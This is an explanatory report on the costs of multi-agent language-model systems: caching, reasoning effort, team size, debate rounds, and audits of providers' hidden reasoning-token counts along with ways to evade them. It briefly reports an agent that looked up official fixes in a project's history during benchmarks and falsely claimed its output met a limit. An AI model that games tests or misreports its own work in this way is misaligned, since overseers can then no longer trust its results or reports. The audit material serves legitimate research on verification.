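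In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) analysed actual charges for Claude Code. Cache writes and reads made up about 87 per cent of the cost they could reconstruct. In a related breakdown of 1,212 sessions, they estimated that hidden reasoning and spending they couldn't assign to anything together made up 19.4 per cent. They inferred that figure rather than reading it from a usage field, and it is best treated as a rough ceiling for hidden reasoning.

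Their result is striking because the runs were short, averaging about four and a half turns in the main experiment, so the agent hadn't had time to build up a long history. In the cost breakdown, 74.7 per cent went on Claude Code's own instructions and tool descriptions, which the model processes on every call, and 3.3 per cent went on tool results. Re-read context can therefore dominate the cost early in a run if the standing instructions are long and the reasoning is brief. Weinberger and Hozez work for a company, PointFive, and their findings may not extend beyond the coding tasks and Claude models they tested.

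The newest evidence, from Park and colleagues, includes two collections of real users' sessions with Claude Code or Codex, more than 18,000 in total. Sessions in the two collections averaged 84 and 87 steps. As the context grew, cached reading rose from 30 to 73 per cent of the cost in the users' sessions, and from 13 to 53 per cent in the researchers' own benchmark runs. Among sessions with a similar amount of context, those with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much as those with fewer. The benchmark runs were much shorter than the real sessions, which suggests that studies based on benchmarks alone tend to understate the cost of cached reading.

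### When reasoning costs more than re-reading

A firm can quickly tell whether reasoning or re-reading context costs more in any call by comparing the prices of output and cached input. If output costs 50 times as much as cached input, writing one reasoning token costs the same as re-reading 50 tokens of context. In a call with 500 reasoning tokens, reasoning therefore costs more than re-reading if the re-read context is under 25,000 tokens, and less if it is over.

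| Model | Output price ÷ cached price | Re-read context that costs as much as 500 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Examples A and B; GPT-6 Luna | 50 | 25,000 tokens |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40,000 tokens |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | 50,000 tokens |

In example B, the context passes that point at the tenth call. Reasoning accounts for more of the spend in the early calls, so the running total for re-reading doesn't exceed the total for reasoning until the nineteenth.

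Longer reasoning raises the threshold. A worker in example A reasons for 8,000 tokens, so even at a ratio of 50 it would have to re-read more than 400,000 tokens for the context to cost more than the reasoning. By contrast, the average session in the larger of Park and colleagues' two collections had 140,000 tokens. With a context that size and a ratio of 100, a call would need 1,400 reasoning tokens to match the cost of re-reading.

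Reasoning is likely to be the largest part of the spend when agents make few calls and think at length in each, as when several models answer the same hard question and another compares their answers. In most coding and much web research, agents make many tool calls with a little thought before each, so re-reading is likely to be the largest part. A system such as ChatDev, where agents converse without making dozens of tool calls each, can fall in between.

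The number of agents matters much less than the number of calls each one makes. If three copies of the agent in example B replaced the three workers in example A, the run would cost about $5.37, and reasoning would make up 25 per cent of that instead of 89 per cent. The team would still have four members exchanging short messages, so its structure alone would not distinguish the two cases. The reasoning share also affects where to look for savings, because a lower effort setting cuts reasoning, while shorter messages mainly cut input and visible output.

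### Errors that distort the share

The most basic problem is a missing field. The records that Weinberger and Hozez used had counts for fresh input, cache writes, cache reads and output, but none for reasoning. A script that fills in a missing reasoning count with zero will make it look as if the system doesn't reason. It is better to leave the count blank and set limits on it, with total output as the upper limit. For a closer estimate, the firm can count the tokens in the visible text it received, including tool requests, and subtract them from the billed output. The remainder is mostly reasoning, with some hidden formatting.

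That subtraction needs the right tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. El Assadi and colleagues found that their embedding models' tokenizers split the same benchmark text into anywhere from 4.4 to 5.5 million tokens. The text must also be readable, so the firm can't count messages between agents this way if they are encrypted, as in OpenAI's multi-agent beta. And because the subtraction relies on the provider's output total, it can't reveal whether that total is false.

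Pooled counts are harder to spot because nothing appears to be missing. Providers differ in whether "output" includes reasoning. In El Assadi and colleagues' data, Google's output count for Gemini excludes it, while the completion count from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, includes it. Either convention works if the firm knows which one applies. Their benchmark cost $154 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but pricing only the "output" field would have given about $52. On Qwen3.6-27B, adding reasoning to a count that already includes it would turn a cost of $103 into about $187.

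Input tokens can be double-counted too. Some records include cached tokens in the input total, so the firm must subtract them before applying the price for fresh input. When a usage record pools several agents, the firm can still work out hidden reasoning's share of the whole system's spend if all the agents use the same model at the same set of prices.

Perhaps the most common error is to treat a share of tokens as a share of cost. *SensingAgents* (2026) describes a team of agents that identifies people's physical activities from motion sensors, using 49,400 input tokens and 12,600 output tokens per sample. Because input tokens outnumber output tokens by about four to one, the paper concludes that "Costs are prompt-bound" and recommends shortening the prompts. But if an output token costs five times as much as an input token, as it does for every commercial model on Park and colleagues'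 list, output accounts for 56 per cent of the cost without caching, and more with it. In the two examples above, reasoning accounts for 73 per cent of the tokens and 89 per cent of the cost in A, and 1 per cent of the tokens and 23 per cent of the cost in B.

A cost formula can have the right structure but use the wrong price. The appendix to Bai and colleagues' paper lists a cached price for GPT-5 that is a tenth of the fresh price, but the formula beneath it uses a fifth. Copying this formula would double the apparent cost of re-reading. (The paper's Sonnet 4.5 breakdown uses a separate formula.) Prices also change, so the firm should save a dated price list with the usage records.

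To explain a bill, a firm should divide its total spending on reasoning by its total spending, rather than average the reasoning shares of separate runs. Example A has a reasoning share of 89 per cent and example B has one of 23 per cent, so the mean is 56 per cent. But a firm that ran each of them once would have spent $1.00 out of $2.42 on reasoning, or 41 per cent. The firm should also measure more than one run of each task, because Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four attempts at a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

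The best general check is to compare the calculated cost with the amount the provider charged. Weinberger and Hozez did this for each run. The gap was typically about 1 per cent, but it was much larger in a minority of runs, and 8.7 per cent of the spend over the whole campaign remained unexplained. They reported the unexplained spend as its own category, which is better practice than spreading it over the others. A firm that can't explain 9 per cent of its bill shouldn't claim to know its reasoning share to within a point or two.

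## Deciding where to cut the cost

Once a firm knows what share of its bill each component takes, it can work out the most a cut would save before it changes anything. If a component makes up a share *s* of the bill and the firm cuts it by a fraction *f*, then

direct saving = *f* × *s*

In example A, writing and reading the messages takes 4.3 per cent of the cost, so halving them saves about 2 per cent. Reasoning takes 88.7 per cent, so halving it saves about 44 per cent. Example B, with one agent and forty tool calls, has different priorities:

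| Component halved | Saving in example A | Saving in example B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 44.3% | 11.5% |
| Re-read context | None | 21.5% |
| Fresh input | 2.7% | 10.1% |
| Visible output, including messages | 3.0% | 6.9% |

The rule holds only if everything else stays the same, and often it doesn't. Halving the messages in example A saves $0.0144, which is the price of 720 reasoning tokens. The orchestrator uses 6,000 reasoning tokens, so the saving disappears if terse messages make it reason 12 per cent longer to work out what the workers meant. Side effects can also increase the saving, because an agent that reasons less may make fewer calls and so re-read less.

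After a cut, the firm should divide the total cost by the number of tasks the system got right. If a change makes each run 30 per cent cheaper but lowers the success rate from 90 to 60 per cent, each success costs 5 per cent more than before.

### The effort setting for each role

When reasoning accounts for most of the cost, lowering the effort setting is a natural first step. In example A, the three workers' reasoning accounts for 71 per cent of the cost and the orchestrator's for 18 per cent. Halving the workers' reasoning would save 35 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the orchestrator's. The orchestrator also writes the final answer, so its mistakes are harder to catch. For both reasons, it makes sense to reduce the workers' reasoning first, especially for workers whose output the firm can test automatically.

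*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at different effort settings on two sets of single questions and two sets of agent tasks. To measure what effort costs when it isn't needed, it looked only at tasks that a model solved at every setting. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on software repairs, the mean cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high. About 44 per cent of the increase was spent on input, because the agent went from 14.7 calls per task to 28.4 and re-read its context each time.

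Turning reasoning off can raise the total cost. On agent tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with no reasoning, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. Turning reasoning off saved the reasoning tokens but raised the input cost from $0.0021 to $0.0258.

More reasoning effort usually raises the overall success rate, but a model can still fail tasks it solved with less. When Sun, Kwon and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from high to extra-high on 89 terminal tasks, it solved five new ones and failed eight it had solved before. They ran each agent task only once per setting, and a follow-up with four runs per task found such reversals about as often as expected by chance. The result is therefore stronger evidence that single runs are unreliable than that extra effort does harm.

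Published tests may also overstate the benefit of high effort. On the software repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official fix in the project's history in 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 per cent at extra-high. After the researchers removed the history and restricted web access, its success rate at extra-high fell from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent. A firm should choose its effort settings by testing them on its own tasks.

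Sun, Kwon and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort setting and moving up only when a correctness check fails. For every model and benchmark, this did at least as well as always using the highest setting, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. With a reliable check, matching the highest setting's performance is almost guaranteed, because the method fails only if every setting fails, including the highest. The method needs such a check, and an agent's opinion of its own work is a poor substitute. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the external test for that limit.

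A firm has cut reasoning effort too far if success rates fall or if agents need more calls to finish. *Ares* (2026) reports that an agent built on the small open model gpt-oss-20b did nearly 20 per cent worse when every step went from high effort to low. Its remedy is a second small model that sets the effort for each step. *PORA* (2026), which also adjusts reasoning by step, reports that long reasoning can help under a large token budget but hurt under a tight one, because it uses tokens that later steps need. Lower effort also shortens the reasoning, which may leave a monitor less to read.

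### Cost variance and list prices

Costs vary so much between identical requests that a small trial can easily mislead. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) compared two ways of asking Claude Sonnet 5 to solve the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. One set effort to high, and the other omitted the setting. Moon treats each as a separate "contract", meaning the full terms of a call, including the model, settings, prompt, output limit and prices. Moon made five calls per problem under each contract.

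The explicit-high calls cost $0.01031 more on average, or about 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from $0.00204 to $0.01974. They got 139 of 150 answers right, compared with 137. Moon detected no difference in accuracy, but the interval for that difference includes gains of up to 4.67 percentage points.

This gap can't be read as the price of extra effort, because Anthropic's documentation gives high as the default for Sonnet 5, so both requests should have had the same setting. The explicit-high call also always went first in the queue, and Moon can't rule out that the order mattered. The median costs were almost equal, about 4 cents each, and the gap came from a few expensive calls. On one problem, which Moon chose afterwards as an illustration, five identical explicit-high requests ranged from a wrong answer costing $0.000648 to a right one costing $0.391888, a 600-fold spread.

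Moon also found that when the effort setting is omitted, it defaults to medium for the GPT-5.6 family and high for Claude Fable 5. Firms should therefore set it explicitly and record it.

Giving the workers a model with a lower list price, instead of lowering their effort, may not save money. Moon cites a finding that the model with the lower list price cost more in about one in three of 336 comparisons. The finding comes from *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which has two versions with different figures. The March version compared eight models, or 28 pairs, on nine tasks, and 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8 per cent) were reversals. The abstract of the May revision reports 32 per cent over twelve tasks, which matches Moon's 336 comparisons. The revision added agent tasks and seems to have changed some of the models, so the higher rate may have more than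 one cause.

In the March version, Gemini 3 Flash had a combined list price for input and output 78 per cent below GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22 per cent more over all nine tasks because it used about six times as many reasoning tokens. When Chen and colleagues set the cost of reasoning to zero, the number of such reversals fell by 70 per cent. They compared costs but not the quality of the answers, so a firm still has to test whether the model that is cheaper in practice is good enough.

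### The number of agents

Removing one of the three workers from example A would cut the cost by 26 per cent, because it would eliminate that worker's reasoning, input and message. It is harder to say whether the firm's work would suffer, because many studies that favour teams let the team use far more tokens than the single agent.

Tran and Kiela tried to remove that advantage in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (April 2026). They compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts, such as where the founder of the company that made a certain product was born. Each system had the same total cap on reasoning tokens, set at values from 100 to 10,000. The single agent could use all its tokens in one call, while the teams divided theirs among their members.

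At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 per cent correct across four models and two question sets, while the best team, a pair of debating agents, averaged 38.8. At 10,000 tokens, the two were almost level, at 42.6 and 42.0. Teams clearly won only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

With the same cap of 10,000 tokens on the harder questions, a single DeepSeek model used an average of 724 reasoning tokens and got 41.7 per cent right, while the debating pair used 2,506 and got 36.0 per cent right.

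Tran and Kiela explain the result with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that a team makes from *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising a document can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The argument assumes that one agent can see everything and use all of it well. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the context with random tokens, a team working in sequence did better than the single agent. Adding irrelevant sentences, a more realistic kind of clutter, narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it.

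The researchers also warn that the reasoning counts for Google's Gemini models were unreliable. With a 10,000-token budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash's API reported an average of 1,687 reasoning tokens, 4.7 times the roughly 359 tokens in the reasoning text it returned. A provider that returned only a summary would produce the same gap, so this is not evidence of overcharging. But for Gemini, the study could match only the budgets requested, not the amount of reasoning done. Debate showed its clearest advantage with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 47.0 per cent in debate and 41.9 per cent alone on the harder questions with a 5,000-token cap, but by the model's own reported counts the debate used three times as many reasoning tokens. The results for the open-weight models are more trustworthy because the researchers could count the tokens themselves.

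A firm can also replace a team by asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies to see how much of the benefit of teams remains when they are compared with this method. In 53 of the 123 cases where a team beat a single attempt, it did not beat repeated sampling. Across all the comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, teams averaged 4.2 percentage points worse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi acknowledges that six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the average describes the nine studies and not teams in general.

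In one of the nine, the gains came from voting rather than debate. Over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single attempt scored 67.0 per cent, five agents that debated scored 71.5, and a plain vote over five answers scored 74.7. The vote also used fewer tokens than the debate, because it counted the answers the debaters gave before they began to talk.

Voting only works when the answers can be counted. For a report or a piece of code, *PACE* suggests comparing an elaborate team with several independent drafts and one more call that reads them all. Example A has the second structure if its workers all receive the same task.

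### Reading or thinking

Debate can also do worse than voting because reading takes up room. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, model an agent whose reading and writing share a fixed window of *W* tokens. With *n* agents, a question of *q* tokens, messages of *m* tokens and a small overhead *c*, each agent's room to think is

*g* = *W* − *q* − (*n* − 1)*m* − *c*

Suppose the window is 4,000 tokens, the question 200, the overhead 100 and each message 500. An agent on its own has 3,700 tokens to think with. In a group of four it has 2,200, and in a group of eight only 200.

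Each extra vote, meanwhile, adds less than the one before, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation *ρ*, then *n* agents are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.25, five agents are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and no number of agents is equivalent to more than four. With a tight window, accuracy therefore peaks at some group size and falls beyond it.

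Nguyen and colleagues tested this on five small open models and four sets of questions. Voting without communication matched or beat debate in 93 per cent of 980 settings, but in a statistical test it was better in only 57 per cent. Debate was better in 0.5 per cent, and there was no statistically detectable difference in the rest. With a 1,200-token window, voting led by 42 points, but by only 13.7 after excluding settings where reading left almost no room to think. At 6,000 tokens, its lead was under one point.

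Their condition for debate to win is

Δ*p* × *φ*(debate) > *p* × [*φ*(vote) − *φ*(debate)]

Here *p* is the accuracy an agent would reach with unlimited room, Δ*p* is how much reading other agents' messages raises it, and *φ* is the fraction of that accuracy the agent achieves in the room it has. If *p* is 80 per cent and reading lowers *φ* from 0.95 to 0.85, the messages have to raise *p* by more than 9.4 points for the agent to become more accurate overall. Nguyen and colleagues measured Δ*p* and found that it was small and sometimes negative.

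Messages crowding out reasoning is less of a problem for a firm using large commercial models, because their context windows are far bigger than the ones tested. The 1,200 tokens of messages in example A would take up little of the orchestrator's window. If each agent has a separate thinking allowance that messages don't reduce, the theory predicts no collapse as the group grows.

Under a spending limit, the trade-off returns but is milder, because input tokens cost less than reasoning tokens. At example A's prices, reading a 400-token message once costs as much as generating 80 reasoning tokens. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that cheaper input makes a larger group worthwhile on the same budget.

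### When more agents still pay

*PACE* derives three conditions under which communication can raise accuracy:

- **Different agents hold different information.** Workers that each search separate sources qualify, but agents that all receive the same prompt don't.
- **An outside check can tell good changes from bad ones.** Running the tests on a program is an example. For a fair comparison, the single agent should have the same check.
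- **The agents make different mistakes.** Using different models can help with this.

Meeting a condition doesn't guarantee a gain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small Llama model different parts of the evidence for a four-way choice. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. One copy with all the evidence scored 92.5 per cent and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. All five agents mentioned all their unique evidence in only 6 per cent of cases. In another test, mixing two different models made their errors less alike but hardly improved the voting results. Stronger models may share evidence better than these small ones, but it is probably better to give one agent all the information when it fits comfortably in that agent's context.

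A team is easier to justify when the material is too large or too messy for one agent to use well, as in wide-ranging web research. Tran and Kiela's tests with corrupted text suggest the same, but they excluded tools, so they are only indirect evidence about real research agents. Agents running in parallel may also finish sooner, and a firm may reasonably pay for that. The firm has removed too many agents if the remaining ones start to miss sources or lose track of details they have already read.

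### The number of rounds

Each extra round makes every agent write again and read what the others wrote. *PACE* expresses the cost of a debate as the number of independent answers the same tokens would buy. For *K* agents and *T* rounds, where each agent reads only the previous round, it is

*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

where *r* is the share of an independent answer's tokens that the model writes. With five agents, three rounds and *r* at one half, the debate uses as many tokens as 35 independent answers. Six rounds use as many as 80. If the agents re-read every earlier round, the figures are about 53 and 218. The bill rises more slowly than these token counts because input is cheaper than output, but limiting agents to the latest round is an easy saving.

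Another round of debate can also make the answers worse. Suppose each round corrects 20 per cent of the agents that are wrong and misleads 10 per cent of those that are right. A group that starts at 75 per cent accuracy gains 5 points and loses 7.5 in the first round, which leaves it at 72.5 per cent. In this simple model, accuracy moves towards 20 ÷ (20 + 10), or 67 per cent, so debate helps only groups that start below that. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's main experiment, the debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4 per cent of questions, while five independent answers were unanimous and wrong on 2.4 per cent.

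A firm can estimate how often a round corrects answers and how often it spoils them by recording each agent's answer before and after the round on tasks with known solutions. If the round spoils more answers than it corrects, the firm should drop it. If the last remaining round still corrects many more answers than it spoils, the firm has probably cut too many rounds.

### Message length

Shortening messages saves little in a system like example A, but it saves more when a message has many readers or stays in context for dozens of calls.

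Shorter messages make it more likely that a worker will leave out something it found, and they give a traffic auditor less to read. Tran and Kiela looked at 124 questions that a single Gemini agent answered correctly and a sequential team got wrong. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. Signs that a firm has shortened messages too much include follow-up questions, two workers doing the same job, and a rise in the orchestrator's reasoning count after the change. Cutting repetition and pasted tool output is safer than imposing a word limit that also cuts findings, sources and doubts.

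### Caching

Caching lowers the price of re-read context without changing the text the model receives, so it carries less risk to quality than the other cuts. It should come first for an agent like the one in example B, where it lowers the bill by about four-fifths.

Caching can't save money for an agent that makes one call and never re-reads anything. If a provider charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write to the cache, caching all the input in example A would add 1.4 per cent to the bill. If reading from the cache is charged at a tenth of the normal price, a single re-reading would recover the extra charge.

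Providers generally match cached text from the beginning of the request, so a changing timestamp near the top can lead the provider to charge full price for everything after it. Changing models partway through a run also loses the cache. *Ares* reports that its method can keep the cache when it changes effort within one model, but a firm using a commercial API should confirm this from the cached-token count in its usage records.

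Because cached text is cheap to process, a firm may also keep text that its agents no longer need. In Tran and Kiela's tests, irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy for both single agents and teams. Removing old tool results can therefore save money and improve the work, but the firm has removed too much if an agent starts repeating searches or reopening files.

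## Checking that the billed reasoning tokens were generated

The reasoning share, and any saving calculated from it, depends on the provider's own count of text that the customer can't read. Researchers have designed three main kinds of audit to test that count. All three can catch crude overcharging, but a provider that knows how they work can evade them. The stronger alternatives are mostly prototypes.

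### What the customer wants to verify

A customer sends a prompt *P* and receives an answer *A* and a reported count *m* of reasoning tokens. The model also generates reasoning *R*, which the customer doesn't see. (*P* stood for profit in an earlier formula, but here it is the prompt.) If |*R*| is the number of tokens the model really generated, token inflation can take two forms:

- **Over-reporting.** The provider reports more tokens than the model generated, so *m* > |*R*|.
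- **Padding.** The provider makes the model generate more reasoning than it otherwise would, then reports the longer count correctly.

Suppose a worker would normally reason for 8,000 tokens. A provider over-reports if it leaves the reasoning unchanged but reports 12,000 tokens. It pads if it adds a hidden instruction to think at length, so that the model actually generates 12,000. At $20 per million tokens, either practice adds $0.08 to the bill. A perfect count of the generated tokens would expose over-reporting but not padding.

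A provider that adds filler to the reasoning afterwards is over-reporting tokens, because the model never generated the filler. Models also produce needlessly long reasoning without any encouragement, which *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats as inefficiency, not dishonest billing.

### Whether any provider has done it

None of the studies discussed here found a provider inflating hidden reasoning. They show, mostly by simulating dishonest providers, that providers have the opportunity and a financial motive to do so. The complaint about the four-character chess answer is still one customer's allegation.

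The nearest evidence from real services concerns visible answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, sent each test question twice, once unchanged and once with an added nudge to write at length. The nudge normally makes the answer much longer, but it adds little if the provider has already pushed the model to write at length. It added little in 7 of the 15 real services tested.

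On four open-weight models, the test wrongly flagged normal service less than 2 per cent of the time. At that rate, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce seven flags, but the rate may be different for commercial services. The researchers count any undisclosed change that lengthens answers as inflation, even one made to improve quality, so the flags can't establish a motive. They also don't concern hidden reasoning. Chen and colleagues cite other audits that found billing deviations of up to 62.8 per cent at gateways, which resell access to other companies' models.

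### CoIn: sampling a committed record

CoIn, short for "Counting the Invisible", lets an auditor check parts of the reasoning without reading it in full. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, designed it for an auditor whom both the customer and the provider trust. It works in five steps:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. Using a model that the auditor chose, it turns each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning.
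2. The provider puts each token's embeddings through a hash function, which returns a short code that changes if the input changes at all. It combines these codes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single code remains. The result is a hash tree, and the last code is its root.
3. The provider gives the auditor the root. From then on, it can't change the record without the root ceasing to match.
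4. If the customer questions the bill, the audit starts with a random 30 per cent of the blocks and a tenth of the tokens in each. The provider hands over those embeddings and the codes the auditor needs to recompute the root.
5. Two small neural networks score whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. If the scores are too low, the audit moves on to another block. It flags the provider only if no blocks remain and the scores are still too low.

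The hash tree is meant to catch a provider that simply reports a bigger number, and the relevance scores are meant to catch filler.

On reasoning from the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, the better version of CoIn had its highest average detection rate, 94.7 per cent of inflated records, when there were three false tokens for every genuine one. When the provider forged only 10 per cent of the tokens, detection fell to 40.1 per cent.

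Honest providers can also fail the check. Used alone, the networks wrongly rejected about 12 per cent of genuine samples when comparing blocks with answers and 17 per cent when comparing tokens with blocks. One likely reason is that real reasoning includes dead ends that have little to do with the final answer. A provider that CoIn wrongly flags must disclose its reasoning to clear itself.

Even honest providers may not want to take part. With 256-token blocks, an audit of an honest record exposed the embeddings of 38 per cent of the blocks on average. Sun and colleagues found that a malicious auditor could use these embeddings to recover much of the meaning of the text, though not the wording.

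### PALACE: predicting the length

PALACE uses only the prompt and answer to estimate how long the reasoning should have been. In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a small language model to predict the number of reasoning tokens, with separate adjustments for mathematics, programming, medicine and general questions. They train it on examples that the provider releases, each with a prompt, the full reasoning and the answer.

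To audit a request, PALACE identifies the request's subject, predicts the number of reasoning tokens and puts a margin around the prediction. It flags the request if the provider's count falls outside the margin. Many flags, or a large gap between the predicted and billed totals, would suggest that the provider is inflating its counts.

The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it came within 33 per cent of the true count. The best versions were correct for 88 per cent of general questions but only 64 per cent of mathematics problems. An auditor using that margin would therefore flag about 36 per cent of accurately reported counts for mathematics problems.

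Totals are more reliable because some of the errors cancel out. For one version of PALACE, the error in the total ranged from 4.8 per cent on general questions to 16.7 per cent on medical ones. But a provider that inflated every count by 5 per cent would still be hard to tell from an honest one. PALACE also needs suitable examples from the provider. Its tests used reasoning from DeepSeek models, not the closed models whose bills customers most need to check.

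### The statistical auditor: testing many counts together

A count can be wrong even when the customer can read all the text, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might generate "Morocco" as one token, and the provider could report it as three: "Mor", "oc" and "co".

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, test for this over a series of requests. For each one, the auditor takes the provider's reported count *m* and estimates *l*, the average number of tokens the model would use to write exactly that text. The estimate requires the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token. The evidence from request *i* is the difference:

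*E*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ

The auditor starts a running score *M* at 1 and updates it after every request:

*M*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ₋₁ × (1 + *λE*ᵢ)

Here *λ* is a small positive number that controls how strongly each request moves the score. The auditor flags the provider if *M* exceeds 1 ÷ *α*, where *α* is the highest acceptable chance of flagging an honest provider. With *α* at 5 per cent, the threshold is 20.

If the provider is honest, the differences average zero and the score has no tendency to rise. The score is then a martingale, so the chance that it ever passes the threshold is at most *α*, provided *λ* is small enough to keep the score from going negative. If the provider over-reports, the score tends to compound. With *λ* at 0.07 and exactly two extra tokens per answer, each request multiplies the score by 1.14, and it passes 20 at the 23rd request. Real differences vary, so detection usually takes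 longer.

In the experiments, the auditor needed fewer than about 70 answers to catch simulated providers that added up to about three tokens to the bill for each answer, and it flagged no honest providers. It can also use saved billing data, so a provider can't avoid detection by billing honestly once an audit begins. But the test can't check reasoning that nobody outside the provider can read, and the auditor needs access to the model's probabilities. Anyone can get that access with an open-weight model, but a closed model would require the provider's cooperation or a legal order.

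### How a dishonest provider could pass

In May 2026, Hoque and colleagues tested all three audits against simulated providers that knew how the audits worked. A provider that inflated its reasoning charges by 1,469 per cent would turn a correct charge of $100 into $100 × (1 + 14.69) = $1,569.

| Audit | Inflation it failed to detect | What the figure covers | $100 of honest reasoning becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
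| CoIn | 1,469% | Average for the most successful of eight methods | $1,569 |
| PALACE | 247% | Average for specially marked answers, after the provider had tampered with the training examples | $347 |
| Statistical auditor | 50.85% | Total over 1,000 requests, with the reasoning visible | $151 |

The inflation applies only to the reasoning part of a bill. If each example's original bill were $100, inflating the reasoning by 1,469 per cent would raise example A's bill to about $1,403 and example B's to about $438. Example B's bill rises less because reasoning makes up only 23 per cent of the original.

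The CoIn figure comes from reusing the model's own reasoning, which naturally passes a relevance test. Wang and colleagues warned in 2025 that CoIn misses repeated fragments. Rejecting exact copies would stop the version that reached 1,469 per cent, but the best remaining method still averaged 985 per cent, which would turn a $100 charge into $1,085. Most of the genuine records had 500 to 1,800 tokens, and even sixteen times that, about 8,000 to 29,000, wouldn't look unusual for a hard question.

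The PALACE figure depends on the provider corrupting the training examples. Without corrupting them, a provider could still raise the predicted count by about 30 per cent on average by rewording its answers to make them longer.

The statistical auditor failed because it multiplies its evidence, so many slightly low counts can keep the score down while a few very high ones push up the total bill. The estimates of *l* also tended to be too high on honest text, which lowered the score and gave the provider more room to inflate its counts. This conflicts with Artola Velasco and colleagues' proof that the estimates are right on average. The conflict may arise because the newer study used stored datasets, while the proof assumes text freshly generated by the audited model.

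The three audits check the relevance of blocks, the plausibility of a length, or consistency over many requests, but none checks the number of tokens generated. They also rely on evidence from the provider under audit, which can run the same test privately and submit only what passes. CoIn's hash tree, for example, proves that the provider hasn't changed its record since committing to it, but not that the model generated the record.

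Auditors can make evasion harder by choosing the scoring model only after the provider has committed to its record. When Hoque and colleagues did this with CoIn, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73 per cent to at most 28 per cent. They conclude that a reliable audit needs evidence the provider doesn't control, but they don't claim that such an audit is impossible.

### Remedies that don't rely on the provider's word

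| Remedy | What it can establish | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | That an approved program ran the model and counted its tokens | A small slowdown and special hardware | Hardware exists; token billing at prototype stage |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | That a specific model performed the computation | Heavy extra computing | Research systems, improving quickly |
| Third-party re-execution | That a model would plausibly produce the recorded text | Up to a second run of each sampled request | Usable for open-weight models; closed ones need special access |
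| Pricing by character | Nothing, but splitting tokens no longer pays | A change to price lists | Proposal |
| Pricing by task | Nothing, but extra reasoning no longer pays | The provider takes on the risk of long runs | Possible by contract; quality needs separate checks |

#### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't secretly read or change. The hardware can sign an attestation, a statement of which program is running inside.

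An enclave that only counts tokens would settle disputes about how to split visible text into tokens, but not disputes about hidden reasoning, because a provider could feed it text that the model never generated and get a valid receipt. The model itself therefore has to run under attestation. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, by Sun and colleagues, puts the loss of throughput from doing this at under 3 per cent, but didn't measure it. Customers would also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

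*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenProv, a prototype built for agent systems whose calls pass through several companies. If a customer authorises two calls, a broker between the agent software and the provider could bill for one twice and omit the other, and every receipt would still be genuine. TokenProv prevents this by having both parties sign each handover. An auditor then matches every call the provider accepted to exactly one receipt and checks the total against the spending limit the customer signed.

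In tests on five models, TokenProv kept 94.4 to 107.4 per cent of normal throughput and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. These figures are for signed receipts, not attested hardware. A provider that signs a receipt can't later change what it reported, but it can still sign a false count. To tie the count to the model's actual computation, TokenProv needs either attestation or a cryptographic proof, which the provider can postpone until someone asks for an audit.

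#### Cryptographic proofs

A proof of inference is a mathematical certificate that a particular model, given a particular input, produced a particular output. The auditor can verify it without repeating the computation. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the model's weights secret, which matters to a company selling a closed model.

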